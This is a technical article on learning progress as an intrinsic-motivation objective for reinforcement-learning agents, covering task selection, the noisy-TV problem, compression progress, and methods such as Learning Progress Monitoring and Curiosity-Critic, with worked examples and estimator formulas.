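# Learning progress as an objective for autonomous agents: how agents choose what to explore, and how this can produce narrow specialists

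## The problem of choosing what to practise

Learning progress is the rate at which an agent gets better at an activity as it practises. In machine learning and robotics, the phrase also refers to a rule for choosing what to practise, in which the agent spends more time on activities where its performance is improving fastest and less on those where it isn't improving. Researchers have built this rule into robots, programs that play video games and, more recently, agents that run on large language models, and psychologists have studied whether people follow it.

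In this literature, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Learning from experience takes a great many attempts, and each one takes time, uses computing power or wears down a motor, so the agent has to divide a limited number of attempts among the tasks it could practise. A designer can sometimes plan the lessons in advance, but this gets harder as the number of tasks grows. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that a designer would have to build graded versions of every task and would often misjudge them, since a version that looks easy to a person may be harder for the robot. The alternative is an automatic curriculum, a rule that chooses the agent's next training tasks based on its performance so far.

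### Some vocabulary

Most of the work uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the function that picks an action for each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward over time.

The designer usually supplies the reward along with the task, such as points in a game, or 1 for reaching a target and 0 otherwise. This is an extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own learning or experience. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) illustrates the difference with two students doing the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can use either kind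 of reward, or a weighted sum of both.

A learning curve plots performance against practice. When performance means the probability of success at a task, the height of the curve is the agent's competence and the slope is its learning progress. Much of the difficulty in this field arises because a curve can be flat for different reasons.

A bandit problem is the simplest formal version of choosing among options with unknown payoffs. It is named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler facing a row of them learns about a machine only by playing it, and has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Choosing what to practise has the same form, with tasks in place of machines, except that the payoffs change as the learner practises. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat task selection this way in *What to Practice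 Next?*, for language-model agents that practise simulated household and shopping tasks. What an agent has learned affects its performance on later tasks, so older observations of a task's value become outdated.

### Five activities

Suppose a robot arm has 1,000 attempts to divide among five tasks. The numbers below are invented, but each row represents a kind of task that real agents face.

| Activity | Success rate now | With practice | Kind of task |
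|---|---|---|---|
| Press a large button | 100% | 100% | already mastered |
| Grasp a block | 10% | 95% after about 200 attempts | easy to learn |
| Stack one block on another | 0% | 90% after about 300 attempts, once grasping is reliable | learnable only after grasping |
| Lift an iron weight beyond the strength of its motors | 0% | 0% | impossible |
| Call a coin toss | 50% | 50% | purely random |

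Only grasping and stacking are worth practising. Grasping should come first because it is a stepping stone, a task that makes another one learnable. Aubret and colleagues give the similar example of a robot that should learn to grasp an object before it learns to put the object in a box. A well-informed teacher would set 200 attempts at grasping and then 300 at stacking, and would have half the budget left.

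Now suppose the robot chooses tasks by reward, with one point for every success. Pressing the button earns a point each time and no other task can earn more, so the robot presses it 1,000 times and learns nothing. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that choosing tasks to maximise immediate success can give language-model agents too much practice on tasks they have already mastered. Rewarding only stacking does not help, because the robot cannot stack yet. It receives zero whatever it does and has no indication of how to improve. Researchers call such rewards sparse. A standard example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must complete a long sequence of specific actions before receiving any reward, and simple exploration methods almost always fail.

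Choosing at random avoids both traps, but the robot learns only one new skill when it could have learned two. Each activity gets about 200 attempts, so the button, the weight and the coin take up about 600. The robot makes its two-hundredth attempt at grasping only as the budget runs out, so nearly all its attempts at stacking come too early to teach it anything.

Random choice is harder to beat than this suggests, however. *A-RSI* (2026), a study of a multimodal model that improves itself without outside training data, found that a randomly refreshed pool of tasks did better than pools selected for being learnable or for past failures. In one comparison, the model hit its length limit before finishing 6.56% of test answers after random refreshing, 12.70% after training on tasks in a "learnable" band, and 14.30% after training that favoured failed tasks. The paper's explanation is that selection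 removed the tasks the model could not finish within the limit, and those tasks gave it the strongest signal about finishing. A task that looks impossible may therefore teach something that the success rate does not record. Zhang and colleagues did beat uniform random choice in all six of their settings, but by margins that ranged from about 13 percentage points to less than one.

An agent could also choose tasks by difficulty. Choosing the easiest task leads back to the button, and choosing the hardest leaves a tie between stacking and the iron weight, both at 0%, which the success rate cannot break. A more sensible rule is to choose tasks of intermediate difficulty, which the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The reasoning is that an agent gets little information from tasks it always solves or always fails. The rule works reasonably well where the agent can improve on every half-solved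 task, but in the example it picks the coin. The success rate for grasping starts near the bottom, passes through 50% and leaves the middle range at the top, while the rate for the coin stays at exactly 50% however long the robot keeps guessing. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), a study of agents in the game *Minecraft*, calls such cases false positives, because a threshold on the success rate lets in tasks on which the agent is making no progress.

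When the robot grasps the block half the time, the coin and the block have the same success rate and differ only in what that rate was fifty attempts earlier.

### The learning-progress idea and where it came from

The proposal is to choose tasks by the slope of the learning curve, not its height. If grasping went from 10% to 30% over the last fifty attempts, its learning progress is 20 percentage points per fifty attempts. The button, the weight and the coin all score zero, apart from chance variation in the coin's score. The robot therefore practises grasping until the curve levels off and grasping also scores zero, then looks for another task. Nobody has to specify in advance how hard a task should be. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) applies this idea to infants. Under its hypothesis, a baby attends to how its arm movements carry its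 hand across its field of view, rather than to the walls, which are too easy to predict, or to the colour of the next passing car, which is new every time but cannot be learned. Seeking progress produces a preference for intermediate complexity without any separate measure of complexity. Some versions use absolute learning progress, which counts decline as well as improvement, because a declining skill may need more practice. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) gives the criterion in that form, as an alternative to choosing goals by difficulty.

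The idea goes back to two 1991 papers by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and at first it concerned prediction rather than skill. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* gave an agent a world model, a component that predicts what the agent will observe next, and rewarded the agent whenever the prediction was wrong. As the model improved, the reward shrank, and the agent became "bored" and moved on. But such an agent would keep watching the coin forever, because it could never learn to predict the tosses. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* instead rewarded the expected improvement of the world model, so that the agent would spend little time on parts of the world that the model already predicted well or was unlikely to predict better. In a small artificial world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly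 lawful, the model's error on the lawful part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

Schmidhuber was interested in faster learning. Sixteen years later, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner took up the principle in developmental robotics, a field that borrows ideas from child development to build robots. They wanted to know whether a robot that maximised its learning progress would pass through stages of growing complexity, as a child does, without anyone planning the stages. They called their mechanism Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity.

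Their simulated experiment resembles the five activities. A two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that reacted to the pitch of the robot's sounds, and the robot tried to predict its distance from the toy. For one band of pitches, the toy moved at random. For another, it jumped to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero and easy to predict. For the third, it stood still, and the distance depended on how the robot set its wheels, which took longer to learn. The robot had no information about these bands. For roughly the first 250 steps, it made sounds of every pitch. Then it concentrated on the band that made the toy jump, and later on the band that made it stand still. It rarely spent time on the random band. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

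The random robot was ahead at first, though. A third of its actions fell in the band worth learning while the other robot was still working on the easy one, and in a typical run the other robot overtook it only after about 3,000 actions. The set-up also made things easier for the rule in one respect, since it contained nothing like stacking. The robot could have learned about the stationary toy at any time, with or without practice on the toy that jumped. The same paper describes a physical robot, a Sony AIBO dog on a baby's play mat with toys to bite and bash, that moved from easy situations to harder ones in a similar way.

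### Predicting the world and achieving goals

In both of these lines of work, the improvement was in prediction. The robot arm's success rates measure how well it reaches goals, and this difference affects what an agent ends up practising. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* distinguishes knowledge-based motivation, where the reward depends on how the agent's predictions compare with what it observes, from competence-based motivation, where the reward depends on how well the agent reaches goals it has set itself. Knowledge-based learning progress is the agent's average prediction error over an earlier run of similar situations minus its average error over a recent run. Competence-based learning progress makes the same comparison for how far the agent fell short of a goal across repeated attempts at it.

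Knowledge-based and competence-based progress often go together, but either can occur without the other. After a few tries with the iron weight, the robot's model correctly predicts that the weight will stay where it is. The robot makes knowledge-based progress for the short time that its prediction error is falling, but its competence does not improve. Similarly, before the robot can grasp, it can get quite good at predicting that the block will not end up on top without getting any better at stacking. An agent can also learn by trial and error to reach a goal without explicitly predicting what its actions will do. Oudeyer and Kaplan expect the two kinds of motivation to produce very different behaviour in many cases, because being able to predict a situation is sometimes only loosely connected to being able to change it.

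In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) distinguish knowledge-based rewards, which concern prediction, from competence-based rewards, which concern control. They observe that researchers use knowledge-based rewards mostly to supplement a sparse task reward so that the agent keeps exploring, and competence-based rewards to build a repertoire of skills, where a skill is a goal together with a policy for reaching it. An agent that decides what to practise is usually building such a repertoire, and for it learning progress means a rising success rate.

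### Improving without becoming capable

When the robot arm's grasping has levelled off, its records for stacking and for the iron weight both consist of a few early failures and show no progress. Stacking has just become learnable, but the robot will find this out only if it happens to try stacking again. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) identifies this as a general limit of the criterion. If an agent has not yet made any progress on a task, past progress gives it no basis for ranking that task, even if practice would now help.

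With only five activities, the robot will probably return to the blocks, since almost any amount of random choice would bring it back to them. But suppose the table also holds a few hundred objects of slightly different shapes, each of which the robot can learn to grasp a little better. Grasping then always offers some progress, and nothing in the rule would send the robot to another activity. It could spend its whole budget on grasping, improving at nearly every step. Pursuing learning progress can in this way produce a narrow specialist, an agent that is highly competent at a few related tasks and at little else, although it could have learned more widely.

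## Rewarding improvement instead of prediction error

Even a narrow specialist learns something, but an agent rewarded for prediction error may learn almost nothing, like the one that keeps watching the coin. Splitting the error into two parts shows why this happens and why rewarding improvement helps.

### Reducible error and irreducible noise

Suppose an event happens with probability *q* and a model gives it probability *p*. Record the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and square the gap between the outcome and *p*. Over many repetitions, the average squared error is

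(*q* − *p*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the reducible part, which shrinks as the model's probability approaches the true one. The second term is the irreducible noise. It does not contain *p*, so nothing the model learns can lower it. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and zero for an event that always happens. Researchers call the corresponding kinds of uncertainty epistemic (reducible with more data) and aleatoric (irreducible).

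In practice, whether something can be learned depends on the learner as well as on the world. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the example of the digits of π. A short program computes all of them, but a learner that only looks for statistical patterns in recent digits will do no better than guessing.

### The noisy-TV problem

Now suppose an agent can either toss a fair coin or press a switch that always lights a lamp. It initially gives heads and the lamp lighting a probability of 0.5 each. Each press of the switch raises its prediction for the lamp by 0.1. Its prediction for the coin is already correct, and for simplicity it stays at 0.5, so every toss produces a squared error of 0.25.

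| Visit | Coin: error | Lamp: error | Coin: fall in error | Lamp: fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

If the agent's reward is its prediction error, the coin and the lamp are equally rewarding on the first visit, and the coin is more rewarding from the second onwards. A hundred coin tosses earn 25 points, while a hundred lamp presses earn 0.55. The lamp becomes less rewarding as the agent learns about it, but the coin's reward never falls, so the agent settles on tossing the coin.

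If the reward is the fall in error, the agent gets no reward from the coin, and gets reward from the lamp only until it has learned to predict it. After that, the agent has no reason to stay with either. The rewards from the lamp add up to 0.25, its reducible error at the start. In general, the rewards from an activity add up to the first error minus the last, because the errors in between cancel. The total therefore cannot exceed the reducible error the agent began with.

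Researchers call the first agent's failure the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static. Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish two versions in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. The television may already be on, so the agent finds noise in a particular place, or the agent may hold the remote control and produce noise by pressing a button. The second version can be worse because the agent can produce noise anywhere.

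Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that a better learner can still fall into the trap. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays blank. In play mode, the display keeps producing random digits and colours, but the agent does not get an answer about the alarm. The agent already knows the rule that generates the digits, so it has nothing to learn from them. Yet under two standard rewards for hard-to-predict observations, every optimal policy chooses play, however much the agent discounts future rewards. Because the agent understands the noise and maximises its reward perfectly, the fault lies in the reward itself.

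### From error to compression

The first of Schmidhuber's two 1991 systems rewarded prediction error. In 2008, he wrote that it had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a predictor will improve whenever its error is high. To reward improvement, the second system used an additional network that learned to forecast how much the predictor would change. Noise gave the predictor wildly varying targets, but over time these did not change its parameters much, and the additional network could learn this.

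He later restated the idea in terms of data compression. A regularity in a stream of observations allows an agent to store the stream in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is short to write down and greatly shortens any record of falling objects. If *D* is some data and *O(t)* is the state of the observer at time *t*, Schmidhuber writes *B(D, O(t))* for how compressible the data is to that observer, which he calls its subjective beauty. How interesting the data is, *I*, is the rate at which this changes:

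*I(D, O(t))* ∼ ∂*B(D, O(t))* / ∂*t*.

An agent that works in discrete steps receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved when its compressor improves:

reward = (bits needed by the old compressor) − (bits needed by the new compressor),

with both compressors applied to the same history.

Better predictions allow better compression because an outcome with predicted probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to store. At a prediction of 0.5, each lighting of the lamp takes 1 bit. When the prediction rises to 0.6, it takes 0.74 bits, so the agent saves 0.26 bits on every lighting in its records. A toss of the fair coin takes 1 bit on average even with the best possible model. Schmidhuber gives total darkness and a screen of white noise as examples of equally boring inputs, since neither becomes more compressible with time. He extends the principle to art, music and jokes, but his evidence there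 is mostly anecdotal.

This reward takes a lot of computation because the agent has to run two compressors over everything it has observed. Schmidhuber listed finding an accurate measure that needs less computation among the open problems. A common shortcut is to measure improvement on only the latest observation. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) defines the learning-progress reward as the log-probability of that observation under the updated model minus its log-probability under the previous model, which is the number of bits saved on that observation. Even this requires the agent to re-score a transition it has already seen. The paper shows that, because of this requirement, the reward cannot be computed in general environments from the prediction errors of an in-context learner, a model that learns from the examples in its input without changing its parameters.

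### Why prediction error stayed popular

The best-known curiosity methods of the late 2010s nevertheless returned to rewarding error, and tried to remove the noise by changing what the agent had to predict. Aubret and colleagues describe three pieces of work that shaped the field. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), by Deepak Pathak and colleagues in 2017, first trains a network to look at two consecutive observations and work out which action came between them. This network has no use for static that the agent cannot influence, so its internal features tend to leave the static out. The agent then predicts those features instead of the raw image, and its error on them is the reward. With no other reward, an ICM agent got through 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

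Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty without predicting the future. A fixed network with random parameters turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the list. The second network's error is high on unfamiliar observations and low on familiar ones. In 2019 RND had the highest score on *Montezuma's Revenge* among the methods in the survey, 8,152 points, but it took nearly two billion steps. Another group's run of RND had reached only 524 points after 100 million steps, fewer than some older methods scored in the same number of steps.

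The third was a large-scale study by Yuri Burda and colleagues. They found that predicting raw images worked poorly, and that features from an untrained random network were often competitive with learned ones. When they added a source of random noise to a three-dimensional environment, their agents stopped to watch it.

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) uses a simple navigation task to show that ICM's filter lets through some unpredictable changes. The agent has to cross a chain of rooms but sees only a small cone in front of it. Turning brings things into view that were absent from the previous observation, so the model cannot predict them however long it trains. ICM's features can't exclude this new information because it helps to identify a turn. The ICM agent spent more of its time turning and less moving forward than an agent whose reward filtered out unpredictable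 changes. With three or four rooms, ICM still did better than the same learning algorithm without an intrinsic reward, but with six rooms the advantage had almost disappeared.

However, when learning can reduce most of the prediction error, the size of the error is a fair guide to how much remains to be learned. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) put 24 intrinsic rewards into the same agent and tested how useful its world model was for later tasks, including simulated walking, a robot kitchen and *Craftax*, a game of gathering and crafting. Plain prediction error had a mean gain of 17.7% across nine settings, ahead of ICM at 12.8% and not far behind RND at 20.1%. It did particularly well in *Craftax* before the agent had any practice on the game's own reward. No reward was best in every setting. The case for rewarding improvement therefore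 depends on how much unlearnable variation the agent will meet, which is a lot for a robot with cameras in an ordinary house.

### Novelty, information gain and disagreement

Three other ways to recognise something worth exploring often appear alongside falling error, and they can lead the agent to explore different things.

A novelty reward depends on how often the agent has visited a state. The simplest version is 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of earlier visits. The reward for the coin and the lamp therefore falls at the same rate, whatever the agent has learned about them. If the agent counts observations instead of places, every frame of television static counts as new.

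Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The usual formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's beliefs after the observation from its beliefs before it, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. Schmidhuber and colleagues used a reward of this kind in 1995. Information gain is so closely related to learning progress that some authors merge the two. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, defines learning progress as a change in the distribution over a model's parameters and treats the improvement in prediction error as an approximation of that change.

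An agent can still gain information while its predictions get worse. Suppose the agent does not know that the coin is fair and considers every bias equally likely. After one toss comes up heads, its beliefs shift towards a coin that favours heads, an information gain of 0.28 bits, and its predicted probability of heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Because the coin is in fact fair, the expected squared error on future tosses rises from 0.25 to about 0.28. With more tosses, the information gain per toss and the change in expected error both approach zero.

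In the alarm example, a reward for information gain leads the agent to inspect the machine, as it should, whenever the agent discounts future rewards. Viteri and colleagues also show that the exact formula matters, using an example in which the agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Two rewards that add up how far beliefs move at each step are higher for learning three bits, because several small movements can total more than one large one, while information gain is higher for learning all four. They also construct a two-button example in which one of the optimal policies for compression progress gathers less evidence than another policy could.

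Estimates of information gain can also fail where the true information gain would succeed. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) placed agents in a grid with patches of slippery ice, where moves had random effects, and squares of lava that ended the attempt. The agent that sought information gain discovered more of the grid than the others, but it kept returning to the ice to predict it better and often slid into the lava.

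Disagreement uses several models, typically five, trained on the same experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions. On the coin, all the models converge on 0.5 and the variance disappears, even though each still has an error of 0.25. Their predictions differ on something learnable but unfamiliar. In the comparison by Keller and colleagues, disagreement gained 19.8%, slightly more than plain error. It has two drawbacks for an agent choosing what to practise. Training several models takes more computation than training one, and disagreement indicates how much the models have left to learn but not how fast they are learning it. If a subject is too hard for all five, their predictions may keep differing indefinitely without any model improving.

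### Learning Progress Monitoring

For a long time, the main obstacle to rewarding improvement was that the difference between two noisy errors is even noisier. *Subjective functions* (2025), which studies expected prediction error instead, identifies noisy errors in sensory space as the main challenge for rewarding improvement. Two recent methods address this noise by training a second network to smooth one of the two errors.

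Hou and colleagues call theirs Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). The agent has a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation and updates at regular intervals. An error model learns from a record of recent errors how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model would be expected to make in a given situation. When a new observation arrives, the reward is

(expected log error of the previous model) − (actual log error of the current model).

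With logarithms, the reward depends on the proportional fall in error. The lamp's error falls by 36% after the first press and 44% after the second, so the reward would rise at first, even though the absolute fall shrinks from 0.09 to 0.07.

A simpler design would run a copy of the old model on the same observation. Hou and colleagues prove that the resulting reward can be negative even when the agent has gained information, while the averaged version is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Their proof assumes independent, normally distributed noise. Because it gives only a lower bound, it doesn't guarantee that larger rewards always go with larger gains.

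The first test used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The LPM reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. A rival method, AMA, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and gave the random transition a higher reward for part of that time. Another, EDT, which rewards observations unlike those already seen in the same episode, never stopped giving the random transition a higher reward. The test shows only how the rewards behave, because no agent acted on them.

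The second test required agents to explore a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states. They received colour images and no external reward. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, LPM agents visited 1,434 states on average over ten runs, more than any rival. They also came first, with 1,340, when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. In the maze without noise, EDT was best, with 1,276 states to about 1,269 for LPM. LPM trailed by more without noise in Mountain Car, a classic control problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. It covered 76.5% of the states, while a disagreement method covered 91.2%. With noise, LPM covered 67.0% and disagreement 61.0%. The other methods covered less, and one fell from 90.9% without noise to 12.8% with it.

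The third test added LPM to the ordinary game score in three Atari games, each with and without random pictures triggered by idle actions. LPM had the highest score in four of the six cases. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in one game and 4.7% in another, and made almost no difference in the third. The strongest method on the clean version of *Space Invaders* scored zero on the noisy one. Across all the experiments, rewarding improvement mainly protects against noise, and it can perform noticeably worse than other methods in a predictable environment.

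### Curiosity-Critic

The second method starts from a failure of the simplest progress reward. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested a reward equal to how much the model's error on a transition falls after the model trains on that transition once. The agent ended up with a worse model than an agent that moved at random.

This can happen with the coin. When a toss comes up heads, the model's prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.6. The error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which gives a reward of 0.09, as much as the lamp's first improvement. But the average error on fresh tosses rises from 0.25 to 0.26, because the model has adjusted to an outcome that doesn't help it predict later ones.

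Bhaskara and Wang begin with a more ambitious reward, the total improvement over all the transitions the agent has ever visited. Computing it directly would take time proportional to the square of the number of steps. But if future rewards count as much as present ones, the intermediate errors cancel, as they did for the lamp, and each visit contributes

(error now) − (error at the end of training).

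For a model that eventually learns everything it can, the second term is the irreducible noise. The noise level isn't available in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each update, the critic learns to predict the error that remains. Its estimate for a place draws on many visits to that place and similar ones, so it varies much less than a single measurement. Curiosity-Critic therefore smooths the error after an update, unlike LPM, which smooths the error before it.

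The test used a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half had a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels that the model could learn. Each cell in the right half showed 200 random pixels, redrawn at every visit. The agent started on the random side of the border. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Final error | Late-training time in learnable half |
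|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| One-step fall in error | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic, separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| True noise level supplied | 1.74 | 95.3% |

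The agent rewarded for prediction error got stuck in the random half and learned almost nothing about the other half. Curiosity-Critic performed nearly as well as the agent that was given the true noise level. Its critic had estimated the noise in the random half to within 5% by step 400, long before the world model had learned the patterns. This is presumably because it is easier to learn how hard something is to predict than to learn to predict it.

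The last column suggests that keeping the agent where it can learn does not fully explain Curiosity-Critic's success. The version with separate estimates spent less time in the learnable half than the random agent did but finished well ahead of it. The agent that followed visit counts spent more time there than the random agent and finished far behind it. Something else must also matter, perhaps the order in which the agents visited the cells or how evenly they covered them. The grid also made random movement more effective, since it had no walls and the learnable half began next to the starting cell. The random agent would probably have done much worse in a maze. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on anything more complicated than this grid.

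### Flat stretches and slow learners

Rewarding improvement lets an agent leave the coin, but the agent can still overlook a subject it has not begun to learn, as the robot arm could overlook stacking. Neural networks sometimes train for a long time with no visible improvement and then improve suddenly, and their error can rise for a while before it falls. Blad and colleagues point out that a reward based on the change in error will be zero while the network shows no improvement and negative while its error rises.

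The critic does not solve this. It learns from the error that remains after each update, so if updates make no difference, its estimate rises to the current error and the reward disappears. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an advantage because an agent with limited capacity should not waste time on what it cannot learn. But the critic cannot distinguish between things the agent cannot learn and things it has not learned yet.

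When an agent learns slowly, random changes in its error can also be larger than its real progress. Suppose each press of the switch raises the prediction for the lamp by 0.001 instead of 0.1. The first press lowers the error by about 0.001. If the prediction for the coin is slightly wrong, say 0.6 instead of 0.5, the error is 0.16 on heads and 0.36 on tails, so it can fall by 0.2 from one toss to the next. The apparent progress on the coin is then 200 times the real progress on the lamp. Comparing average errors over longer periods helps, but the agent then takes longer to notice changes.

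Blad and colleagues measured this drawback by letting a learner choose among four groups of labelled images under several rewards. When up to 75% of the labels in a group were noise, a learner rewarded for error chose mostly from the noisiest group. A learner rewarded for the change in error did not, but its choices oscillated and it reached its final accuracy more slowly than one that chose at random. It was also the slowest when all the labels were learnable.

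Blad and colleagues propose measuring progress inside the model. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Examples with random labels push in directions that cancel out over time, while examples of a pattern the model is starting to learn keep pushing in the same direction. The reward is high when an example pushes on parameters that recent examples have been moving consistently. In principle, this could detect learning before the error starts to fall. In the room-crossing task, an agent with this reward still reached the goal in the six-room version, where ICM had stopped helping. But with the labelled images, the agent favoured tasks in the same order as one rewarded for the change in error, and learned no faster than one choosing tasks at random. Blad and colleagues leave a test on a real plateau to future work.

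## Measuring learning progress

An agent that wants to practise whatever would improve fastest cannot observe that improvement before it has practised. For a task *m*, Pappalardo and colleagues write the learning progress over the next *n* training decisions as

LP = (performance on *m* after *n* more decisions) − (performance on *m* now).

Most methods use the recent change in performance to predict future progress, assuming that an agent that has been improving at a task will keep improving for a while. This can be misleading because the change is estimated from a limited number of attempts, so luck affects the estimate. Even a perfect estimate describes the agent as it was before its latest training, and further practice may go differently.

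### Comparing two windows

The most direct estimator takes the agent's latest attempts at a task, splits them into an older and a newer half, and compares the two. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, used it for robots that set their own goals. They typically measured competence as minus the squared distance between the goal and the place the robot reached, and treated it as zero once the robot was close enough. For the last ζ attempts, the score is

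interest = | (total competence, older half) − (total competence, newer half) | / ζ.

This is half the difference between the two averages, but the halving doesn't affect the ranking as long as ζ is the same everywhere. The windows are measured in attempts rather than time, so a task the robot has abandoned keeps its last score no matter how long ago the robot last tried it.

How much luck enters the estimate is easy to work out for tasks with a pass-or-fail outcome. If the success rate is *p*, the average of *n* independent attempts has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With 20 attempts in each window and a success rate near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is

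√(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.16.

If the agent's true success rate has risen from 50% to 55%, the gain is only a third of the standard error. The newer window will contain fewer successes than the older one about 32% of the time, and the same number about 12% of the time. For the gain to be twice the standard error, each window would need about 800 attempts. The robot arm in the opening example had 1,000 attempts in total for its five activities.

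Ranking many tasks makes this worse, because the highest score is likely to be inflated by chance. If an agent kept such records for 100 coins, the largest apparent gain would average about 40 percentage points, even though no coin can be learned. The noise is smaller for tasks the agent nearly always fails or passes. At a success rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.07.

Measuring over a longer period helps, up to a point. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, OpenAI's *Minecraft* study, works out the trade-off for an agent that runs *n* trials now, compares them with *n* trials from a time Δ*t* earlier, and divides the difference by Δ*t*. The expected squared error of the estimated slope is approximately

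2σ²/(*n*Δ*t*²) + *c*²Δ*t*²/4,

where σ² is the variance of a single trial and *c* is the curvature of the learning curve, meaning how quickly its slope is changing. The first term is noise, which shrinks as the gap grows. The second is bias, which grows with the gap because the average slope over a long period is out of date. The best gap is (8σ²/(*n**c*²))^(1/4).

Suppose the success rate is near 0.5, each point has 200 trials, and the slope, measured per thousand steps, rises by 0.1 every thousand steps. The best gap is then 1,000 steps, and the typical error in the slope is 0.07 per thousand steps. With only 20 trials at each point, the best gap is about 1,800 steps and the error is 0.13. Using a tenth of the data therefore less than doubles the error, provided the gap is right. But the formula requires the curvature, which the agent doesn't know, so in practice someone has to choose the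 gap by judgement.

### Slopes and moving averages

Comparing two halves ignores the order of attempts within each half. Fitting a straight line uses all of them. If the agent scored *x*ᵢ at time *t*ᵢ, the least-squares slope is

Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*) / Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²,

where *t̄* and *x̄* are the averages. For 40 evenly spaced pass-or-fail attempts, this lowers the standard error of the estimated gain from 0.16 to about 0.14, so it makes only a modest difference to the noise.

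Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, tried two ways of estimating progress from the slope of a line fitted to scores. Their Naive algorithm has the learner practise a task several times in a row and fits the line to those scores, which wastes attempts when the task offers no progress. Their Window algorithm fits the line to the last few scores on each task and uses the times of those attempts, so a change spread over a long period counts as slow progress. They also tried a simpler estimator, which takes the change in score since the last attempt at the same task, *r*, and smooths it with a running average, *Q* ← α*r* + (1 − α)*Q*. They tested these methods by teaching a neural network to add numbers. The Window algorithm did best when a single setting limited the length of both numbers, and the Naive algorithm did best when the two lengths varied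 separately. They ran each method only three times, so these results are weak evidence for either algorithm.

OpenAI's *Minecraft* agent used two running averages for each task:

*p*_fast ← (1 − α)*p*_fast + α × (latest measured success rate)

*p*_slow ← (1 − α)*p*_slow + α*p*_fast.

The slow average smooths the fast one a second time, so it responds later. Learning progress is the difference between them. If the success rate climbs steadily, the fast average trails it by about 1/α updates and the slow average trails it by twice as much, so the difference settles at the gain made over that many updates. When the success rate levels off, both averages catch up and the difference returns to zero. The method stores only two numbers per task, but it reacts late, both when the agent begins to learn a task and when it has finished.

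To compensate, *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* passes both averages through a reweighting function before subtracting them:

LP = | *f*(*p*_fast) − *f*(*p*_slow) |, with *f*(*p*) = (1 − θ)*p* / (*p* + θ(1 − 2*p*)) and θ = 0.1.

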